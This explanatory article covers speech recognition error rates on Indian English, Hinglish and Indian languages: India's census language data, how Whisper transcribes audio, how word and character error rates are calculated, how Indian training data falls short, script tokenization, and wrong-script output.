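# Speech recognition accuracy on Indian English, code-mixed speech and Indian languages

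## India's languages, speech recognisers and error rates

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. It is used for video captions, dictation, voice assistants and the automated menus of telephone help lines. Recognisers built for the world market make more errors on Indian speech than on American or British English. This is true for Indian English, Hindi mixed with English, and most Indian languages. The gap varies greatly between systems, and in 2026 it shrank quickly for those trained on large collections of Indian recordings.

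### How India speaks

The latest official language figures are from 2011. The government postponed the 2021 census because of Covid-19, and enumerators will cover most of the country in January and February 2027, according to The Hitavada's *POPULATION CENSUS from January 25 to February 28, 2027* (2026). The new questionnaire again asks for mother tongue and other languages known, The Pioneer reported in *Census 2027 to collect mobile, Aadhaar, bank accounts, ID details alongside caste* (2026).

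In the 2011 census, enumerators wrote down whatever name a person gave for their mother tongue. They were told not to argue or to decide whether it was "really" a dialect of something else. This produced 19,569 names. In *Language* (2018), the Office of the Registrar General, India, reduced these to 1,369 mother tongues and grouped the larger ones into 121 languages. Of these, 22 are "scheduled" languages, meaning they are listed in the Eighth Schedule of the Constitution, and 96.71% of the population has one of them as a mother tongue. The thirteen largest are below, each with the script people in India usually use for it.

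| Language | Speakers in 2011 (millions) | Share of population | Family | Usual script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi (as grouped by the census office) | 528.3 | 43.63% | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Bengali | 97.2 | 8.03% | Indo-Aryan | Bengali |
| Marathi | 83.0 | 6.86% | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |
| Telugu | 81.1 | 6.70% | Dravidian | Telugu |
| Tamil | 69.0 | 5.70% | Dravidian | Tamil |
| Gujarati | 55.5 | 4.58% | Indo-Aryan | Gujarati |
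| Urdu | 50.8 | 4.19% | Indo-Aryan | Perso-Arabic |
| Kannada | 43.7 | 3.61% | Dravidian | Kannada |
| Odia | 37.5 | 3.10% | Indo-Aryan | Odia |
| Malayalam | 34.8 | 2.88% | Dravidian | Malayalam |
| Punjabi | 33.1 | 2.74% | Indo-Aryan | Gurmukhi |
| Assamese | 15.3 | 1.26% | Indo-Aryan | Bengali-Assamese |
| Maithili | 13.6 | 1.12% | Indo-Aryan | Devanagari |

About 78% of Indians speak an Indo-Aryan language, which is distantly related to English, and about 20% speak a Dravidian language, which is unrelated to it. Roughly 1% speak an Austro-Asiatic language, such as Santali (7.4 million speakers), and roughly 1% speak a Tibeto-Burman language, such as Bodo (1.5 million).

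The Hindi row combines several mother tongues. Only 322.2 million of the 528.3 million people it counts, or 61%, gave "Hindi" as their mother tongue. Another 50.6 million said Bhojpuri, 25.8 million said Rajasthani and 16.2 million said Chhattisgarhi. The law partly determines what is counted under Hindi. The census office included Maithili up to the 1991 census, but a constitutional amendment of 2003 made it a scheduled language, and the tables for the 2001 census, published after the change, list it separately. A product that advertises support for Hindi may therefore not work for a Bhojpuri speaker, and the only way to know is to test it on Bhojpuri.

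In the same data, only 259,678 people, or 0.02% of the population, gave English as their mother tongue. But about 129 million knew it, second only to Hindi, and more than 99% of them had it as a second or third language, according to Open's *The India We Miss*. Tamil speakers were the largest group among them, followed by Hindi speakers. The term "Indian English" therefore covers many accents, each influenced by the speaker's first language.

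More than 26% of Indians told the census that they spoke a second language, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Language Atlas of India, 2011*. The census misses the English of people who use English words all day but would never claim to know the language. Josh Talks' *Building Voice of India* (2026) gives an everyday example: वह doctor के पास गया (*vah doctor ke pās gayā*, "he went to the doctor"). Linguists call this use of two languages in one conversation or sentence code-mixing, though some authors prefer "code-switching", and the mixture of Hindi and English is popularly called Hinglish. There is no sharp line between a mixed-in English word and an established Hindi loanword, and "doctor" could be either.

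### From sound to text

The earliest speech recogniser was Radio Rex, a 1920s toy that Jurafsky and Martin describe in *Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026). It was a celluloid dog on a spring, and sound energy at around 500 Hz released the spring. Current systems also begin by measuring a sound's energy, but they measure it at many frequencies at once, a hundred times a second.

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, is a well-documented example. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes it. Whisper takes audio in 30-second segments and processes each in the following steps.

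1. **Frames.** The software converts the audio to 16,000 samples per second and cuts it into overlapping windows, each 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds after the last. For each window it computes the energy in 80 frequency bands, narrow at low pitches and wider at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Thirty seconds of speech becomes a grid of 3,000 columns by 80 rows, called a spectrogram.
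2. **Encoder.** A neural network processes this grid. Its first layers merge neighbouring columns, which halves their number to 1,500, and the later layers (32 of them in the largest Whisper model) let information flow between any two moments in the segment. What comes out is a list of 1,500 vectors, each a summary of a short stretch of sound in the light of everything around it.
3. **Decoder.** A second network produces the text, one piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and the pieces already produced. It goes on until it produces a marker for the end of the transcript.

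The pieces are often smaller than words. The procedure that builds the vocabulary starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the sequences that occur most often in a body of text, so frequent words become single pieces, while rare words are split into several. This matters for Indian scripts because a Devanagari character takes three bytes in the standard encoding, while a Latin letter takes one. The name दिल्ली (Delhi) has six characters, or eighteen bytes, so without merged pieces for Devanagari the decoder would need eighteen steps to write it. Radford and colleagues used an existing English vocabulary for their English-only models but refitted it for the multilingual ones to avoid this fragmentation.

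Before any words, the decoder produces a language label, one of 99 in Whisper's case. (A user who knows the language can set the label instead.) With *x* for the audio, *ℓ* for the label and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on for the pieces of text, the probability of a whole transcript is a product of the probabilities at each step:

P(*y* | *x*, *ℓ*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*, *ℓ*) × P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*, *ℓ*) × P(*y*₃ | *y*₁, *y*₂, *x*, *ℓ*) × …

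Since *ℓ* appears in every factor, a wrong label can cause errors in everything that follows it. Everyday spoken Hindi and Urdu are very close, but the Hindi label makes output in Devanagari more likely, and the Urdu label does the same for Perso-Arabic script. The scheme also has no label for mixed Hindi and English, so a Hinglish sentence must be labelled as one or the other.

The networks learn from audio paired with text. Whisper's developers gathered 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts, spread very unevenly across languages, and cut it into 30-second segments with the matching text. Each training step adjusts the network's internal numbers, 1.55 billion in the largest model, to make the next piece of the actual transcript slightly more probable.

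Whisper's developers ran one program to detect the spoken language in each pair of audio and text, and another to detect the language of the text. If the two disagreed, they dropped the pair from the transcription data, but if the text was in English, they kept it as an example of translation. A Hindi video with English subtitles would therefore have trained Whisper to translate Hindi but not to transcribe it.

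The decoder also learns patterns from the text that have little to do with the sound. Early versions of Whisper often inserted speakers' names that were plausible but nearly always wrong, because many transcripts on the internet name the speaker, while the audio seldom identifies them. The developers fixed this with fine-tuning, a short round of further training, on a subset of transcripts without speaker names. Any design of this type still risks producing fluent text unsupported by the audio when the sound is unclear.

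### Counting errors

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). To compute it, an evaluator takes a reference transcript, which a person has checked against the audio, and lines up the recogniser's output with it word by word, choosing the alignment that needs the fewest corrections. Then

WER = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

where *S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of words missing from the output (deletions), *I* the number of extra words (insertions) and *N* the number of words in the reference.

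Suppose someone says मुझे कल सुबह दिल्ली जाना है, "I have to go to Delhi tomorrow morning", and the recogniser returns मुझे कल सुबह बिल्ली जाना.

| Reference | Transliteration | Gloss | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| मुझे | *mujhe* | to me | मुझे | |
| कल | *kal* | tomorrow | कल | |
| सुबह | *subah* | morning | सुबह | |
| दिल्ली | *dillī* | Delhi | बिल्ली (*billī*, "cat") | substitution |
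| जाना | *jānā* | to go | जाना | |
| है | *hai* | is | (missing) | deletion |

The recogniser made one substitution, one deletion and no insertions against six reference words, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 0) / 6, or 33.3%. WER counts both errors equally, even though a Hindi reader would hardly miss the final *hai*, whereas replacing "Delhi" with "cat" ruins the sentence.

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters. The reference has 22 characters, leaving out spaces and counting each vowel sign as a character. The output has one wrong character (ब for द) and lacks the two that make up है, so the CER is 3 / 22, or 13.6%. CER is usually lower than the word error rate because the other characters in a word with one wrong letter still count as correct. The difference is largest in languages that build long words out of many parts, such as Tamil and Malayalam, where one wrong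 suffix makes a whole long word count as an error.

Insertions have no upper limit, so neither does WER. Josh Talks, an Indian company that built the Voice of India benchmark with the research lab AI4Bharat and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, gives the example of a real two-second clip in which a speaker says अमिताभ बच्चन, the name of the film star Amitabh Bachchan. One version of Whisper transcribed it as "I m not a cent". The reference has two words and the output has five, none of them right. That makes two substitutions, no deletions and three insertions, so the WER is (2 + 0 + 3) / 2 = 250%. WER can also exceed 100% across a whole test set. OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini Transcribe scored 295.9% on the benchmark's Gujarati recordings, under a more lenient version of WER. Subtracting WER from 100 therefore doesn't give the percentage of words transcribed correctly.

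The error rate also depends on how an evaluator averages. Pooling the two examples above gives seven errors over eight reference words, or 87.5%, while averaging their two percentages gives 141.7%. Josh Talks pools its scores by reference word count, which keeps a few short clips with very high error rates from dominating the total. Figures from different sources may not be comparable if they were averaged differently.

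Plain word error rate (WER) allows only one correct spelling for each word, but words in Indian languages often have more than one. If the reference has "doctor" in Latin letters and the recogniser writes डॉक्टर, WER counts an error, even though readers would accept either spelling.

### Reading aloud, talking, and the telephone

A word error rate (WER) is hard to interpret unless you know what kind of speech was tested. Read speech is recorded from people reading prepared sentences aloud, typically one at a time in a quiet room. Spontaneous speech is unscripted, so people hesitate, restart, laugh, talk over each other and switch languages mid-sentence.

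Javed, Nawale and colleagues (2024) collected read and unscripted speech in all 22 of India's scheduled languages for *INDICVOICES*. For the read part, participants read aloud sentences translated from Wikipedia. For the rest, they answered open questions or acted out everyday scenes with a partner, such as bargaining in a shop. Only 9% of the 7,348 hours collected was read speech.

Researchers have known for decades that spontaneous speech is harder to recognise than planned speech. Until the mid-1990s most of them worked with planned speech recorded in laboratories or quiet offices, according to the handbook chapter *Speech Recognition* (2013), and error rates rose when they moved on to conversation, where pronunciation varies much more. At that time a typical system got 5 to 10% of words wrong in dictated newspaper text, but that figure is now out of date.

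The more lasting problem is that a good score on read speech may not carry over to other kinds of speech. LibriSpeech, a widely used English test set, consists of people reading audiobooks. The best WER on its easier portion fell from 5.3% in 2015 to 1.4% by 2022, compared with 5.8% for a human transcriber. Yet Radford and colleagues found that systems trained on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as a human on other English recordings, even when they matched or beat the human on LibriSpeech. They explain that the LibriSpeech comparison was uneven, because the systems had trained on hundreds of hours of the same kind of audio and the human had not. An Indian system's excellent score on read sentences may be misleading for the same reason.

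The recording channel also affects recognition. Digital audio can only represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a wideband recording at 16,000 samples per second reaches 8,000 Hz, while narrowband telephone audio at 8,000 samples per second stops at 4,000 Hz. Traditional phone lines cut off at about 3,400 Hz. Vowels remain fairly clear, but consonants such as *s* and *f* lose more because much of their energy is above the cutoff, which is why people spell out their names over the phone. Whisper converts all its input to 16,000 samples per second, but resampling a phone call doesn't restore the missing frequencies.

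Josh Talks deliberately recorded its benchmark over narrowband phone connections, because most Indians encounter speech recognisers in customer support, automated phone menus and field operations. Javed and colleagues listed twenty earlier datasets of Indian speech, and only four contained any narrowband audio.

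## How much Indian speech global systems were trained on

Few developers of global systems have published how many hours of each language they used for training, but OpenAI did so for the first version of Whisper. It trained the model to transcribe speech using 438,218 hours of English audio, 12 hours of Hindi and 1.3 hours of Bengali.

### Whisper's hours, language by language

Radford and colleagues separately counted hours of transcribed training audio, which pairs speech with text in the same language, and translated training audio, which pairs speech with English text. The table lists both alongside the number of mother-tongue speakers in India in the 2011 census. That number excludes speakers abroad, such as Bengali speakers in Bangladesh and Urdu speakers in Pakistan, whose speech may account for some of the hours.

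| Language | Transcribed hours | Translated hours | Mother-tongue speakers in India, 2011 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 438,218 | not applicable | 0.3 |
| Tamil | 136 | 1,484 | 69.0 |
| Urdu | 104 | 1,990 | 50.8 |
| Hindi | 12 | 5,438 | 528.3 |
| Telugu | 4.3 | 987 | 81.1 |
| Kannada | 3.8 | 90 | 43.7 |
| Bengali | 1.3 | 1,988 | 97.2 |
| Punjabi | 0.8 | 117 | 33.1 |
| Marathi | 0.6 | 288 | 83.0 |
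| Nepali | 0.6 | 133 | 2.9 |
| Malayalam | 0.5 | 892 | 34.8 |
| Gujarati | 0.3 | 208 | 55.5 |
| Sanskrit | none | 195 | 0.02 |
| Assamese | none | 136 | 15.3 |
| Sindhi | none | 46 | 2.8 |
| Odia | none | none | 37.5 |
| Maithili | none | none | 13.6 |

Eleven of India's 22 scheduled languages have transcribed speech, and three more have only translated speech. The other eight don't appear under their own names. They are Bodo, Dogri, Kashmiri, Konkani, Maithili, Manipuri, Odia and Santali.

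Whisper's training audio includes about 264 transcribed hours in the eleven languages, or 0.04% of the total. Tamil and Urdu make up 240 of those hours, which leaves roughly 24 for the other nine languages, the mother tongues of some 960 million people in India. Hindi has fewer hours than Icelandic, which has 16, although Iceland has fewer than 400,000 inhabitants.

Whisper can be set to any of 99 languages, but its training data included transcribed speech in only 75. It will produce text when set to Assamese, for example, although its training included no Assamese speech paired with Assamese text. The hours of transcribed speech in a language predict Whisper's error rate in that language fairly well.

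### Plenty of speech, few captions

Indian languages have about 14,000 translated hours in the table, which is 11% of all Whisper's translation data, but they make up only 0.2% of its non-English transcription data. So OpenAI found a lot of Indian speech on the internet, but seldom with a transcript in the language spoken.

This follows from the source of the captioned audio, which the developers acknowledge came "primarily from English-centric parts of the internet". Someone captioning a Hindi lecture or film clip for an English-speaking audience will probably write the captions in English. The language check described earlier classed such clips as translation data.

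The same check could also discard good Indian material if either of its two programs got the language wrong. Many people type Hindi in Latin letters, and a text detector may not recognise it. An audio detector could easily mistake spoken Hindi for Urdu, even in a clip with correct Devanagari captions. Radford and colleagues don't report how many pairs they lost this way, so these causes are likely but unmeasured.

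Another set of filters removed transcripts that other speech recognisers had produced, to keep Whisper from learning to imitate older software. The developers looked for typical signs of machine transcription, such as text entirely in capitals or lower case, or text without commas. The capitalisation check is useless for Devanagari, Tamil and the other scripts of India, which have no capital letters. After training an early model, the developers also checked sources by hand, starting with large ones that had high error rates. They found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, along with machine-made captions that the filters had missed.

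The figures depend on software that sometimes misidentified the language. Welsh has 8,263 translated hours, the fourth-largest total of any language, but Radford and colleagues found that most of it was English audio with English captions, which the audio detector had mistaken for Welsh. The 195 hours of Sanskrit are also suspect because so few people speak it. Some of the 5,438 Hindi hours could be English spoken with an Indian accent, although nobody has published a check. The transcribed hours are more reliable because two separate programs had to agree on the language.

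The translated hours had some value for recognition, because Whisper uses the same encoder for transcription and translation. The encoder therefore processed thousands of hours of Hindi speech during training, but the decoder had only 12 hours of Hindi speech transcribed in Hindi to learn from.

### Later versions and other global systems

OpenAI's next large model, Whisper large-v2, used the same data. The developers trained it for two and a half times as many passes and added techniques that keep a model from memorising its examples. The data changed in 2023 with large-v3, which was trained on 1 million hours of audio with transcripts from the internet and 4 million hours that large-v2 had transcribed, according to OpenAI's model card. The card doesn't break either figure down by language. Machine-made transcripts, which the developers had tried to keep out of the first version, now made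 up most of the data. This was an easy way to get more examples in languages that large-v2 already transcribed accurately, but in languages it transcribed badly, the new examples would have contained its errors.

Google and Meta reduced the need for captions in another way, by first training an encoder on audio without any text and then using a smaller amount of transcribed speech. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in Meta's models. The software hides short stretches of a recording, and for each hidden moment the model must pick the correct sound from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones from elsewhere in the same recording. This teaches the model which sounds tend to occur together without transcripts, but it still needs transcribed speech to learn spelling.

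In one documented case, even this first stage used little Indian audio. Meta trained its 2021 model, XLS-R, on 436,000 hours of audio in 128 languages. Samin, Kobir and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating self-supervised, weakly supervised and fully supervised training approaches*, put the Bengali share at 100 hours, which is far more than Whisper's 1.3 hours but only 0.02% of the total. The Bengali audio came from Common Voice, the Mozilla Foundation's collection of volunteer recordings, mostly of sentences read aloud. By 2024 Common Voice held 373 transcribed hours in eight Indian languages, according to a survey of datasets by Javed and colleagues.

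Google's Universal Speech Model (USM), from 2023, was trained on 12 million hours of untranscribed audio in more than 300 languages, then on a smaller transcribed set. These totals don't show how much of the audio was Indian speech.

Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project covered more than 1,100 languages, with an average of about 32 hours of transcribed speech each. It could cover so many because Christian organisations had recorded readings of the New Testament in them. That average is far more than the 18 minutes of Gujarati in Whisper's training data, but Keren and colleagues note that the recordings, though high in quality, feature only a handful of speakers per language. Scripture read aloud is also very different from the speech in a call to a bank.

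Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, is the largest of these efforts by number of languages. Its developers used 4.3 million hours of untranscribed audio and 120,710 transcribed hours in 1,690 languages, an average of about 71 transcribed hours per language. Their language list gives resource levels instead of hours. Assamese, Gujarati and Punjabi are in the high group, Awadhi and Dogri are in the middle one, and Bodo and Kashmiri are in the low one. Whisper's 2022 training data included no transcribed Assamese.

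Meta also paid for new recordings in 348 languages, most of which had little or no existing data. It planned to have ten native speakers of each language answer questions for an hour each. The questions were available in English and six other languages, none of them Indian. Meta's funding for partner projects went to African languages and to Common Voice. For Indian languages, the developers relied more on existing data. The public datasets they name include iMaSC, a Malayalam dataset, but not the large Indian collections IndicVoices, Shrutilipi and Vaani, although the paper mentions Vaani elsewhere as a notable project. Some speech from these collections may still be in the internal and licensed data, which the developers don't itemise.

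Much more transcribed Indian speech now exists than any of these developers have reported using. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) describes an Indian recogniser whose developers combined public datasets into 30,565 hours of transcribed speech. That total includes 3,615 hours of Hindi, 300 times as much transcribed Hindi as Whisper had. Another project, *Monsoon* (2026), collected about 3,500 hours in each of seven languages.

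Companies that sell speech recognition usually disclose less about their training data than research papers do. When OpenAI released its GPT-4o transcription models in March 2025, it did not publish a table of training hours by language like the one for Whisper. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Amazon Transcribe list the Indian languages they support, but not how much speech they used for each. The problem goes beyond Indian languages. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with four unnamed commercial services and warned that some of them might have trained on the recordings used in the test.

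### Indian accents in the English data

Whisper was trained on 438,218 hours of English, which may include plenty of Indian English. If just 1% of those hours came from Indian speakers, that would be about 4,400 hours, some seventeen times the transcribed total for all Indian languages. But OpenAI's table doesn't divide English by accent. The filters identified language but not accent, so OpenAI may not know the share either.

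One result in the same paper suggests that a large total of English training audio may not cover every accent. VoxPopuli, a dataset of speeches in the European Parliament, has a separate test set of English with non-native accents. The smallest Whisper model got 11.6% of words wrong on the ordinary English set and 18.8% wrong on the accented set. Large-v2, which is about forty times larger and was trained on the same kind of data, cut the first error rate to 7.0% but the second only to 18.6%. These speakers are Europeans, so the numbers can't be applied to India. Part of the remaining error could come from faulty reference transcripts, which a better model can't fix. None of the English test sets in the paper is devoted to Indian English.

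Older English datasets are no more informative about accent:

- **LibriSpeech**, the audiobook dataset, has a speaker list that gives each reader's name and sex but no accent, so nobody can work out an Indian share from it. Its creators sorted the readers into a "clean" and an "other" group according to how well an existing recogniser did on them. That recogniser had learned from American newspaper readings, so an Indian reader was more likely to land in "other".
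- **Switchboard** is a set of American telephone conversations from around 1990. It does record dialect, but its categories are regions of the United States. The Indian share is presumably close to zero.
- **Common Voice** asks its English volunteers about their accent, and one of the answers covers India and its neighbours. The question is optional and many people skip it. Any Indian share calculated from the labels describes only those who answered.

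There is no published figure for how much Indian English any of the large global systems was trained on, although about 129 million Indians might use it with a recogniser. By contrast, Whisper's published figure for Gujarati is 18 minutes of transcribed speech. *SraVaani 1.0* lists 1,709 hours of English from Indian datasets, which suggests how much is publicly available. This equals 0.4% of Whisper's English total.

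### Few hours, the wrong speech, or too few speakers

Training data is easiest to measure in hours, but a language can have many hours and still be badly represented if the recordings contain a kind of speech that users rarely produce, or come from too few people and places.

Whisper had few hours of training audio for almost every Indian language. In newer public datasets, this shortage affects the smaller languages. The data behind *SraVaani 1.0* covers 65 languages and dialects, and the thirteen largest account for 76% of the audio. These now include Bhojpuri, Chhattisgarhi, Magahi and Maithili, each with more than 1,000 hours. Another 24 varieties have less than one hour each, and several of those have fewer than 100 recorded utterances.

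The bottleneck is often transcription rather than recording. *VAANI* (2026) reports on the Vaani project, which collects speech district by district. The project had collected 14,868 hours of Hindi but transcribed only 957 of them. For Angika, a language of eastern India, it had 101 hours and had transcribed less than four. Untranscribed speech can help in the kind of pre-training that Meta and Google use, but a model needs transcripts to learn which written words match the sounds.

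Many speech datasets rely on people reading from a script, which is a poor substitute for conversation. Among the global systems, the clearest case is MMS, whose training data includes readings of the New Testament. The Indian equivalent is news broadcasts. AI4Bharat's Shrutilipi dataset has 6,457 hours in twelve languages, including 1,620 in Hindi and 1,015 in Marathi. *Vistaar* (2023) classes it as read speech because it comes from All India Radio news bulletins. Newsreaders work from a script, in formal language, with a good microphone. Only five of the earlier Indian datasets that Javed and colleagues compared with their own include any conversation.

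*Vividh-ASR*, a benchmark paper for Indian languages, found that models fine-tuned mainly on studio readings got much worse on spontaneous or noisy speech, even after training on thousands of hours of Hindi. It calls this "studio-bias".

Data cleaning can further reduce the amount of code-mixed speech in training data. *SraVaani 1.0* removed every transcript that mixed languages or scripts before training its model. This makes the data tidier, but it also removes examples of the way many Indians talk. The loss isn't visible in a count of hours per language, because the remaining hours all carry the right label.

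Some datasets have too few speakers or districts. One Marathi dataset has 109 hours of speech from only 36 people, or about three hours each. For variety, the project recorded people in a village, in urban slums and at a university, but 36 speakers can cover only a few of the ways in which 83 million people speak. IndicVoices, by comparison, has 16,237 speakers in 22 languages, with an average of about 27 minutes each. For a fixed number of hours, recording more people for less time each will cover more accents.

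Accent and everyday vocabulary also vary by region, so Javed and colleagues aimed to record each language in 60 to 80% of the districts where it is the main one. By their 2024 paper, they had reached 145 of India's 742 districts. *VAANI* has Hindi recordings from 153 districts but Tamil recordings from only 11.

A less obvious gap is speech from people with little schooling. People who can't read can't easily contribute to a dataset of read sentences, although voice interfaces may be most useful to them. Javed and colleagues collected mostly unscripted speech and reserved at least 15% of places for people with no schooling.

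## How a shortage of training data turns into errors

A recogniser trained on too little data in a language gets more words wrong in that language. It can also make stranger errors, such as writing Bengali speech in the Hindi script or replacing an Indian name with an English phrase.

### Hours and error rates

Radford and colleagues compared Whisper's hours of transcribed speech in each language with its word error rate (WER) on FLEURS, a public test set of Wikipedia sentences that native speakers read aloud in 102 languages. When they plotted the logarithms of the two numbers, the languages lay fairly close to a straight line, with a squared correlation of 0.83. WER halved for every sixteenfold increase in hours. Since the fourth root of 16 is 2, this means that

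WER ∝ hours^(−1/4)

Whisper's training data included 1.3 hours of Bengali, and its WER on the language was 104.1%. A training set of 1,000 hours would be 769 times as large. The fourth root of 769 is about 5.3, so the formula predicts that WER would fall by a factor of 5.3, to roughly 20%. Further gains require far more data, because cutting errors to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much speech.

The table shows the measured results for Whisper large-v2. The "expected" column isn't from the paper. It starts from Tamil's score and uses the formula to estimate each other language's score from its hours of training data.

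| Language | Transcribed hours | Measured WER | Expected WER, starting from Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 136 | 17.5% | (17.5%) |
| Urdu | 104 | 22.6% | 19% |
| Hindi | 12 | 21.5% | 32% |
| Telugu | 4.3 | 99.0% | 42% |
| Kannada | 3.8 | 37.0% | 43% |
| Bengali | 1.3 | 104.1% | 56% |
| Punjabi | 0.8 | 102.4% | 63% |
| Marathi | 0.6 | 38.3% | 68% |
| Nepali | 0.6 | 47.1% | 68% |
| Malayalam | 0.5 | 100.7% | 71% |
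| Gujarati | 0.3 | 102.7% | 81% |

The formula predicts error rates poorly for individual Indian languages. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali have lower error rates than it predicts. They are related and share the Devanagari script, so training in one may have helped with the others. Bengali, Punjabi, Malayalam and Gujarati have word error rates (WER) just over 100%, which is roughly what a recogniser gets when almost none of its words match the correct transcript. The lower error rates in the table are probably understated, because Whisper's scoring software removes vowel signs from Indian scripts before comparing words. *Benchmarking Multilingual Speech Models on Pashto* (2026) cites a finding that this lowers WER by 10.7 to 34.1 points without any improvement in recognition.

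Telugu is one of the largest outliers in the paper. Radford and colleagues noticed that many languages with worse results than expected have their own script and are only distantly related to the Indo-European languages that dominate the training data. They suggested that Whisper could apply little of what it had learned from other languages, that its word-piece vocabulary suited these scripts badly, or that the data was worse, but they didn't test these explanations. Script and language family probably aren't the whole explanation, because Kannada is also a Dravidian language, has a similar script and had slightly fewer hours of training data, yet its WER was only 37.0%. The earlier large model, which had the same data but less training, scored 69.8% on Kannada and 100.6% on Telugu. Changes in training therefore nearly halved the Kannada errors without any new recordings, but hardly helped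 Telugu.

A correlation across languages can't show what would happen if one language got more data. Languages with thousands of captioned hours on the internet also tend to use the Latin alphabet and may have better captions and recordings, which may explain some of their lower error rates. Radford and colleagues also trained medium-sized models on parts of the dataset. The average WER across languages fell from 92.4% with 3,405 hours to 36.4% with sixteen times as many, but only to 29.2% with the full 681,070 hours. This experiment increased the data for every language at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of adding data for one language either.

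Part of the problem is vocabulary. At two words a second, Whisper's 18 minutes of Gujarati would contain about 2,200 words, many of them repeats. The Gujarati recordings in the Voice of India benchmark contain 43,006 different words, according to Josh Talks. A decoder trained on so little Gujarati has to spell most of those words without having produced them in training.

*Beyond WER* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) recorded the 50 most probable pieces of text at each step of Whisper large-v2's output for 20 languages. In languages with fewer training hours, the correct piece ranked lower on average, and the decoder assigned a lower probability to the piece it produced. All 20 languages use the Latin alphabet, because in trials with other scripts, such as Chinese and Amharic, Whisper often wrote Latin letters instead, which would have spoiled the comparison. The same pattern probably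 holds for Indian languages, but this study didn't measure it.

### Indian scripts in small pieces

A vocabulary built mainly from English text has few pieces for Indian scripts. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) explains that if the text contained too little Devanagari for a letter's three bytes to merge into one piece, the decoder needs three steps to write that letter. Half of all Devanagari characters start with the same two bytes, so the vocabulary may have a piece for that pair, but the decoder still needs a second piece to complete each letter.

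OpenAI refitted the vocabulary of its multilingual models to avoid this kind of fragmentation, but much of it remains. *Enhancing Whisper's Accuracy and Speed for Indian Languages through Prompt-Tuning and Tokenization* (Tripathi, Gothi and Wasnik, 2024) reports that Whisper splits "I love my country" into 4 pieces in English, 27 in Hindi and 79 in Malayalam. The Malayalam sentence has 31 characters, so each character takes about two and a half pieces on average.

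*BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) measured this over larger samples of text. In Brahmic scripts, the family that includes Devanagari, Tamil and most other scripts of India, Whisper's vocabulary averages less than one character per piece, compared with a median of 2.38 across all 102 languages in the study. A text in a Brahmic script generally uses less than 3% of the vocabulary.

Whisper large-v3 produces about 73 pieces a second on the hardware Singh and colleagues used, whatever the language, so text that is split into more pieces takes longer to transcribe. A typical test sentence took 0.7 seconds in Latin-script languages and 1.6 seconds in Brahmic ones. The real difference may be larger. After fine-tuning on each language with the old vocabulary, the Brahmic figure rose to 2.8 seconds, probably because the original model had often produced something shorter than the correct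 text. Fine-tuned models with a new vocabulary for each language took 1.4 seconds.

The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. Each piece is another chance for the decoder to make a mistake, but the pieces aren't independent. Once the decoder has written the first byte of a Malayalam letter, the next byte is easy to predict. Treating the pieces as independent therefore exaggerates the problem. Under that assumption, a decoder that got each piece right 99% of the time would write the 4-piece English sentence perfectly 96% of the time, the Hindi one 76% and the Malayalam one 45%.

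The experiments suggest that speed suffers much more than accuracy. Tripathi and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized Whisper model on eight Indian languages, with and without 250 extra pieces for each language. The extra pieces cut the average processing time for the test recordings from 45 minutes to 24, but WER fell only from 20.15% to 19.67%. With 1,000 extra pieces per language, WER rose to 21.48%, probably because new pieces start with random values and the project had too little training data for that many.

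Singh and colleagues found that languages with the largest reductions in pieces also tended to have the largest drops in character error rate, though the link was only moderate. They also trained these models on extra text, which makes the cause harder to identify. The extra text made little difference with the old vocabulary in the 17 languages they tested, of which only Tamil is widely spoken in India. The new vocabulary therefore seems to have helped, at least in combination with the extra text.

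### The right words in the wrong script

A recogniser that confuses two languages may write one in the script of the other, an error called wrong-script output. Urdu is the clearest Indian case because everyday spoken Urdu is so close to Hindi. Josh Talks' *How well does ElevenLabs Scribe v2 understand Indian Speech?* (2026) tested a recogniser from the American company ElevenLabs on the Voice of India telephone recordings. It used the orthographically informed word error rate (OIWER), which accepts any listed valid spelling of a word.

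Scribe v2 wrote 955 of 13,739 Urdu segments (6.95%) in Devanagari. These segments contained 52.3% of all its Urdu word errors, because nearly every word in them counted as wrong even though Scribe v2 had recognised most of the words correctly. When Josh Talks used software to convert the segments to Perso-Arabic letters, without correcting any words, the Urdu OIWER fell by 7.62 points, from 17.9% to about 10.3%.

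The same conversion hardly helped in five other languages.

| Language | Segments in the wrong script | Script used instead | Share of word errors, before → after conversion | Cut in OIWER (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 6.95% | Devanagari | 52.3% → 17.2% | 7.62 |
| Gujarati | 4.40% | Devanagari | 7.9% → 5.7% | 0.43 |
| Odia | 4.38% | Telugu, Devanagari or Bengali | 12.0% → 10.6% | 0.31 |
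| Punjabi | 2.82% | Devanagari | 8.5% → 5.4% | 0.44 |
| Kannada | 2.80% | Telugu | 7.7% → 5.4% | 0.34 |
| Telugu | 0.34% | Tamil | 0.9% → 0.6% | 0.06 |

In one of the published Odia clips, the speaker begins ଏଇ ଅନୁଭବ ଆମକୁ (*ei anubhaba āmaku*, "this experience … us"), which Scribe v2 transcribed as यह अनुभव ने हमको (*yah anubhav ne hamko*). Apart from the word for "experience", which the two languages share, these are Hindi words, so converting the letters would only produce Hindi in Odia script.

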